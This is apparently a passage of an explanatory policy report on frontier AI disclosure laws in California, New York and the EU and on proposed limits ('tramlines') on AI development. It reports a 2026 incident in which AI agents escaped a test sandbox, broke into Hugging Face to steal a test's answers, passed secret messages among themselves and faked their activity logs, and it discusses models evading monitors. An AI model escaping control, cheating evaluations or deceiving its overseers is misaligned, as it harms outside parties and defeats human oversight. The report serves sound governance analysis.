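# Transparency requirements and development limits ("tramlines") for frontier AI

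## What are transparency requirements and tramlines for frontier AI?

Transparency requirements and tramlines are two kinds of rule for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A transparency requirement legally requires a company to tell the public or a government what models it has, how it tests them, what safety practices it follows and what has gone wrong. Tramlines are binding limits that let AI development continue but keep its pace, scale or risk within a set range.

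The word "tramlines" comes from the rails that keep a tram on its route, and it has no settled use in AI policy. People who favour such limits mostly speak of "pacing" AI development, and "speed limits" expresses the same idea. Several American states have passed disclosure laws, but the limits exist mostly as proposals from 2026, some of which their authors call tentative.

### Frontier models and how companies use them

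A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were frontier models in mid-2026, but neither will remain one for long because AI capabilities are improving quickly. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that a successor two years later could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

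A company has to know in advance whether a statute applies to it, and "most capable" is too vague a test for that. Lawmakers have therefore relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days of continuous use. A developer can estimate this total before training begins, but it measures danger only indirectly. Sexton, in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, written for the think tank Third Way, accepts compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions to follow capability as the technology changes. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses other elements that a legal definition could include, such as measures of capability, how much is known about a model and the setting in which people use it.

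Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Anthropic's charts, for example, list Claude Mythos Preview twice, once when staff gained access and again when the company released it. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, write that companies appear to use their best models for weeks to months before the public sees them.

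An incident in July 2026 showed that this matters in practice. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI system broke out of an isolated test environment. They then breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI described the unreleased system as a research prototype it had never intended to release. The incident happened during a test rather than everyday internal use, but an unreleased model had still done harm outside the company that built it.

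People worry most about the use of AI for AI research. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose a model designs the experiments, writes the code and runs the training for its successor, and the successor repeats the job in half the time. After a few rounds, human staff might no longer understand what they were supervising. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and writes that nobody has reached that point and that it is not inevitable. Journalists often use the term more loosely, for AI taking over meaningful parts of the work. In that looser sense, the process has begun. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, though people still chose most of the goals.

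### How disclosure and limits depend on each other

A transparency requirement lets a company do as it likes, provided it reports what it does. A developer could announce that it was about to hand all its research to an AI system it did not fully trust, and still comply. The disclosure law would require nothing more, though publicity might shame the company into stopping and officials might use other powers against it.

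A limit on development does not by itself give enforcers the information they need to check compliance, and companies now keep much of that information to themselves. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes one such limit among several options. Each frontier developer would have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers, leaving less for building new models. An outsider can see the products a company sells and perhaps how much electricity its data centres draw, but not how it divides its computing between customers and research. The AI Futures Project would therefore send in auditors to look at the records, with access much like that of privileged employees. It allows that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough, if backed by legal protection for them and harsh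 penalties for the company.

The information needed to enforce a limit need not be the same as what the public gets. Developers already publish system cards, reports that accompany a model and describe its tests, capabilities and safeguards. Even a candid, thorough system card can be useless for enforcing a 70% rule, because it describes one model around the time of its release, while the rule covers what the whole company does every day. A government with a good public disclosure law could therefore still lack most of the information it would need to enforce a limit. Developers would probably give the more detailed records to auditors or officials in confidence, because the records would reveal trade secrets and, if leaked, help rivals catch up.

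Disclosure also bears on where to set the limits. Fist and Khan want thresholds that identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and they point out that people who disagree about the future could still agree on these thresholds. Someone who doubts that AI research will ever speed up dramatically loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. But officials can tell whether a company has crossed such a threshold only if they know what is happening inside it, and Fist and Khan put transparency about automated research first on their list of preparations.

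Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for the same order in a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Wolfe wants to begin with stronger domestic transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because voters and legislators cannot make decisions about things they do not know. Wolfe adds that transparency will not by itself stop an international race. Limits have very little value without disclosure. The case for starting with disclosure seems strong even for people who doubt that limits will ever be necessary, because it has some value on its own.

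### From the SB 1047 veto to *Pacing the Frontier*

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The first large legislative fight came a year later in California, over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024.

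Within weeks, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher proposed a milder approach, disclosure, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Disclosure was easier to accept because it required lawmakers to settle less in advance. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains the company's reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, he writes, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Reports on tests and incidents would instead supply evidence for better rules later. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) later passed transparency laws. In the same essay, Amodei argues that the risks have now arrived and that disclosure is no longer enough.

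On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world could use to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask any company to slow down now.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day and counted 1,134, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi quotes a count that the signatories were about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google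 DeepMind, so the letter is better evidence of what senior researchers think than of what the whole workforce thinks.

In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws followed with their own letter, calling on the laboratories to immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Tramlines, pauses, bans and licences

"Pacing" drew so many signatures partly because it is vague. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed and wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who signed as Vie McCoy opposes any stop. The measures people have in mind forbid different things.

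| Measure | What it restricts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Tramlines | The pace, scale or risk of development | Training more capable models, within the limits |
| Pause | All gains in frontier capability, for a time | Use and sale of existing models |
| Ban | A class of system, until someone lifts the prohibition | Everything outside that class |
| Licence to release | Release of a model without approval | Training and internal deployment |

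Even supporters of tramlines mean different things by the term. For the AI Futures Project, pacing means controlling when companies in a country develop AI systems beyond a chosen level of capability. Fist and Khan would restrict only the riskiest automated research and redirect the freed staff and computing power to safety work and to spreading existing AI through the economy. They say such limits need not slow innovation overall.

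Tramlines and a pause differ in degree. Under the rule about serving outside customers, a company that must give them 70% of its computing power can still train new models with some of the rest, but a 100% requirement would leave none for training. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap until rules that permit training are ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a longer halt. States would stop dangerous advances in capability until development could proceed without catastrophic risk, and people would keep the safe applications they already have. Such a halt could last a very long time if nobody finds a way to meet its condition, which would make it hard to distinguish from a ban.

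Calls for a ban usually concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual work. More than 50,000 people signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support (reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter). *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. A country could adopt such a ban alongside tramlines, which govern how development proceeds rather than where it may end up. A recent American proposal to ban AI data centres is much blunter. Fist and Khan object that it would hold back useful applications of AI along with the research that worries people.

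Tramlines are most easily confused with licences to release a product, because several heads of AI companies have proposed something like such licences. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their plans. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model's release, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees. It would begin with voluntary pre-release reviews and could later control market access. Sam Altman of OpenAI favours a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies.

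A licence of this kind applies only when a company wants to release a model to customers. Until then, the company may train as large a model as it can afford and use it to develop the next one. The OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face would not have needed approval, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The licence's reach therefore depends largely on how the statute defines deployment. Amodei's plan would require tests for automated AI research as well as for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and would let the government block "deployment" of a model that failed. If "deployment" included use inside the company, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could use it to build a successor, and the licence would work as a tramline.

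## What must developers disclose under the laws already passed?

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring frontier developers to explain in writing how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to a government office. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU's requirements began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.

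The American laws mostly hold a company to what it has promised in its own documents. The European regulator can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

### SB 53 in California

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices, since they hold most of the technical knowledge. In return, they would disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies would check it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that his later bill, SB 53, would build on these recommendations. In the same month, Anthropic published a transparency framework with much the same content, under which large developers would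 publish their safety frameworks and system cards, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

The statute, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Fraud, bias and addictive chatbots fall outside the law unless they lead to harm of that kind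 and size.

The main duty falls on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including:

- how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and what it does then
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

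The law does not specify what any of these must contain. An analysis written for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier draft of the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they handled catastrophic risks.

However, the statute requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and failing to do so is a violation. The developer may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore limit its obligations under this rule by committing to less in the framework.

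The second public document is a transparency report, due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

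SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A company can therefore use a model internally for months before it must publish a report. During that time, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the confidential portal that receives these summaries. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

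Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours, and the report goes to the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
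- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the attorney general can sue to enforce SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

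### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and its first version was quite different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that Hochul complained the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

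The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes much of its text from California's law. The original act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final version adopts California's definition of the models covered. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, so a Californian company cannot avoid it by keeping its offices out of the state.

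Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, file disclosures with the state. When Governor Hochul signed the act, she announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

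New York has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules. In California, Cal OES can make rules only to recognise equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, and a separate department can recommend new definitions to the legislature but cannot adopt them. This difference in rulemaking power may eventually matter more than the difference in deadlines, because if an incident exposes a gap in the reporting rules, New York's regulator may be able to close it without a new statute.

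### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under the European law, any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

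Europe's list of risks is longer than California's. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. SB 53 and its public reports do not give Californian officials comparable notice of a training run.

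A Code of Practice supplies detail that the Act lacks. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A company that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Under the Code, a company writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time of release. The public gets only summaries, and only where these would help people assess or reduce the risk. In California, the framework and the release report are public from the start.

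act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Code's commitment on incidents. Signatories must track, document, report and correct them throughout a model's life, including before release. The Code allows two days for an initial report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

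Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its recall, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice*. A 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule.

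| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Models | Above 10²⁶ training operations | As in California | Presumption above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Public documents | Safety framework; report with each release | Safety framework and other risk documents | Summary of training content; safety summaries where useful |
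| Sent to officials | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Disclosure filings; incident reports | Notice of a new model; detailed model report; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

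### How the laws decide whom to cover

All three laws start with training compute, partly because officials can check the calculation. But compute becomes a less reliable indicator of what a model can do as capability improves in other ways.

Better algorithms are the simplest case. Suppose reaching a given level of ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year, and improved methods cut that number to a third each year. Next year a developer could reach the same level with about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. California's law would cover the first model but not the second, although the two would be equally dangerous.

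Developers can also distil a model, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less computing. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it does not mention the computing a company uses to generate training data. The preamble to the European Act counts that as well. Neither counts computing used after training, when a company can get better results by letting a finished model reason for longer or by running many copies as a team.

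A fixed threshold can also cover too many companies. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will use over 10²⁶ operations to train models that are far from the frontier. SB 53's revenue test exempts most of those companies from the heavier duties. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million, so a large corporation cannot avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

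The revenue test also has a gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train the most capable model in the world without counting as a large frontier developer under California law. Anthropic's 2025 framework suggested closing this gap by covering companies with either roughly $100 million in annual revenue or roughly $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital equipment.

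Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan took that idea further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed regulating companies rather than models, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. This approach suits the risks of internal deployment, which depend on how the whole company behaves and may not come from any single model. Regulators also wouldn't have to argue over whether each new version counts as a separate model. But the approach would miss a small company that obtained a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying someone else's released model. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

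Capability would be the most direct test, since it is what people worry about. But nobody can measure it until the model exists, and the result then depends on who does the testing and how hard they try. Europe uses capability to supplement its compute threshold. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or reach to be equivalent.

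California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Definitions based on compute and revenue meet both criteria better than definitions based on capability. It seems best to combine a spending test to identify the companies with some power for officials to add a model that the test misses.

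### One developer under three laws

Larkspur, an invented company, is based in San Francisco and sells its models in New York and Paris. Its revenue last year was $700 million. In February 2027 it starts training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Larkspur must tell the European Commission about the model within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. It has already published a safety framework in California and New York, and filed its disclosures in New York. It does not have to notify Californian officials of the training run.

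Training ends in June, and Larkspur's engineers spend the summer using the model to write code. If the company assesses whether this internal use could cause a catastrophe, it sends Cal OES a summary. Customers and the public still have no report on the model, and no rule yet requires Larkspur to publish one.

In July the model escapes from a test environment, breaks into a supplier's servers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $2 million. Three of California's four incident categories clearly do not apply. The fourth applies only if the model deceived Larkspur and the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Larkspur's lawyers could reasonably advise that it does not apply. New York defines an incident the same way, so its 72-hour deadline may never start.

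If Larkspur has signed the European Code, it is supposed to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the company might argue that the Act does not yet apply, because it has not put the model on the European market.

Larkspur releases the model in September. It publishes a system card that meets California's reporting requirement, sends a longer report to the EU's AI Office and posts a summary of its training data. If it skips the report California requires, the fine is at most $1 million, about 0.14% of its revenue. A comparable failure in Europe could bring a fine of up to €18 million if its turnover is €600 million.

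Small changes in Larkspur's revenue or training compute would change which rules apply to it. If its revenue had been $400 million, it would have needed no safety framework in California and faced no fine under SB 53. If it had trained the model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, neither American law would have applied to the model, but the European one still would have.

### The compliance record so far

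SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety framework. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for safeguards at that level to prevent the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project found no sign that the company had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

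The dispute shows both the strength and the weakness of making companies follow their own rules. Because OpenAI's promise and its system card were both public, an outside group could compare them and allege a specific violation. But OpenAI had written the promise and could say what it had meant. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice by Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, lists how detailed these frameworks must be among the decisions California must make early. A vague framework is hard to violate, so requiring more detail would probably improve enforcement more than raising the fines.

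The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a much harder test of the law, and it sounds like the kind of event lawmakers had in mind. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to publish them and let outside investigators in.

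Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had explained in July why this might happen. California, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, and three of the four categories require harm to people or enormous damage. The fourth requires deception, and it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had only used every available means to finish their task. The breach happened during an evaluation, but not one designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

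Later evidence weakens the state's conclusion. In late August the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception. Whether this also shows increased catastrophic risk is arguable, but Snow testified before METR's report came out. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the law makes a developer's duty to report depend on facts that often only an investigation could establish. They would require developers to report surprising or dangerous behaviour even when it harms nobody, and would let regulators demand details afterwards.

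Europe's rules worked better this time. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, and concludes that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. An escape involving only unreleased models would probably be a harder case, since the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market.

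It is less clear what Europe did with the report. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the breach "has been silence", according to Tech Policy Press. The AI Office describes confidential talks with companies, or "technical compliance dialogues", as its "first tool of choice". It may have pressed OpenAI hard in private, but outsiders cannot tell, which is a drawback of sending the best information only to a regulator.

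The public also doesn't know how many incidents companies have reported to California. Individual reports are confidential, and Cal OES does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. At the August hearing, when the law had been in force for seven months, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark mostly reflects how little the committee could see. The disclosures that companies must publish are easier to check. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect.

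California's strongest response to the breach has relied on other laws. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI answered that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

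### Does disclosure change anything?

"Transparency washing" is the charge that companies publish information to look accountable without changing what they do. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute used the phrase in 2021 for technology companies that offered openness about their procedures instead of limits on their power. Applied to frontier AI, the charge is that a safety framework is easy to write, commits the company to little and gives legislators a reason to require nothing more.

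Much of the record supports this. The largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to, according to SB 53's own findings, so the law partly made an existing practice compulsory. On the state's reading of OpenAI's most serious case, the company could lose control of agents dozens of times without triggering a mandatory report. Formal commitments also do not seem to match good practice very closely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, ranked Mistral last although the company had signed the European Code. That index measures safety in general rather than compliance with disclosure law, and it appeared just before European enforcement began, so it is weak evidence of what the enforced rules will achieve.

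Prosecutors and rivals can, however, compare a published statement with the company's conduct, and SB 53 makes it unlawful to mislead people about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework. Attorney General Bonta's suit shows that such comparisons can lead to court, although he is relying on a consumer law that predates SB 53. The politics also shifted quickly once people knew about the breach. By late August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

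That is good evidence that disclosure matters, but it doesn't show that the disclosure laws make a difference. The account that changed people's minds was voluntary, and a company with more to hide could have kept quiet in California without clearly breaking the law. The washing charge therefore looks strongest against the state's incident rule, which did not produce a report in the most prominent case so far. It is weaker against the published frameworks, because the Midas Project's complaint at least forced OpenAI to explain what its promise meant. Neither episode shows a company making a model safer because SB 53 required it to publish something, but the law is less than a year old, and such an effect would be hard to see from outside.

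California's government has decided not to wait for more evidence. Newsom ordered agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The governor's office announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are not yet law, but they would widen incident reporting, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the state, rather than each company, set the minimum safety standards.

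## What would disclosure of work inside the labs add?

Most of the public documents the law requires appear only when a company releases a model, sometimes months after staff have started using it to build its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described this gap before any of the American laws passed, and warned that internal systems are the ones outside researchers understand least.

By August 2026 these systems were doing a great deal of work. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Fortune (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday.

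Internal models can also be riskier than the versions customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff often use versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or start training runs. Officials may not know there is anything to ask about, because nobody outside the lab sees internal models, including the customers, researchers and journalists who notice what released models do.

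The quarterly risk summaries that California and New York require fill only part of this gap, because they omit the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper also describe a company that assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day through February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report.

### Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures

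Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the 2024 Foundation for American Innovation proposal that helped turn the American debate towards disclosure. They disagreed about SB 1047, but both thought the public could not sensibly debate AI policy without knowing what companies were building. They suggested four measures, which lawmakers could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

- A company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, as its own safety plan defines one. It would not have to explain how it got there, and a federal agency could make the announcement without naming the company.
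- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its safety cases, including those for internal models, with redactions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Regulators would not have to approve it.
- Employees who reported violations of the law or extreme risks would have legal protection.

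The first measure would give the public time to prepare, which it now lacks. Suppose a model learns in March to carry out cyberattacks on its own, and its developer plans to release it in September. An announcement in March would give hospitals and banks six months to strengthen their defences. It would reveal no technique, but rivals would learn that the capability was achievable, which would help them decide what to research. Making the announcement anonymous would do little to hide the company's identity, because so few companies are at the frontier. A company could also delay the announcement by defining "major" capabilities loosely in its safety plan.

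Publishing a model's principles has few downsides, and OpenAI and Anthropic already do it. Users can then tell whether strange behaviour is intended. Safety cases are more sensitive because they describe unreleased models and their safeguards. Outside scientists could find mistakes in them, although the company could ignore the criticism.

Lawmakers have taken up parts of this list. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's act. Fist and Khan's Institute for Progress report describes a federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that comes close to the first measure. The bill would require a company to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Fist and Khan also want Congress to pass a new law requiring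 companies to publish their models' principles.

Ball and Kokotajlo have since taken different positions. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), Ball compares safety plans that nobody checks to unaudited company accounts, and calls for private bodies to verify the plans. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project now favours publishing almost everything.

### Regular reports on internal models

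*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report on their internal use of models every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. The reports would cover any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research, safety testing or producing training data, even if customers can use the model too. Regular reports would show gradual changes in use that a single announcement about a new capability would miss.

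Under this proposal Larkspur, the invented company from the previous section, would have to report in June, when its engineers began relying on the model, and not only at its release in September. The report would explain how long agents worked without human direction, whether the company had tested if the model could fool its monitors, and which uses it prohibited. Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four questions:

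- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question would probably be the most useful to a regulator. If a company reported that experts reviewed 80% of changes in spring and 30% in autumn, the regulator would know to ask why, though the reason may be harmless, such as better automated checks. Without the report, the regulator might learn of the drop only after a faulty or sabotaged system had shaped a released model.

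The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the details in confidence. If published, those details could reveal a new training run to rivals long before the model's release. A description of the company's monitoring could also help a hacker, or a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, to evade it. Confidential channels would reduce both risks. Companies may also avoid examining their own practices closely if they have to report what they find, and confidentiality would do less to prevent that.

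### Measuring the automation of AI research

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. They are especially concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation widens the gap if agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, but it could narrow it if AI tools become good at checking. The table gives seven of the metrics, with Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it is.

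| Quantity | What an increase might mean | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by internal AI agents | Agents are doing more of the research | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing staff, or training runs are growing | High | Moderate |
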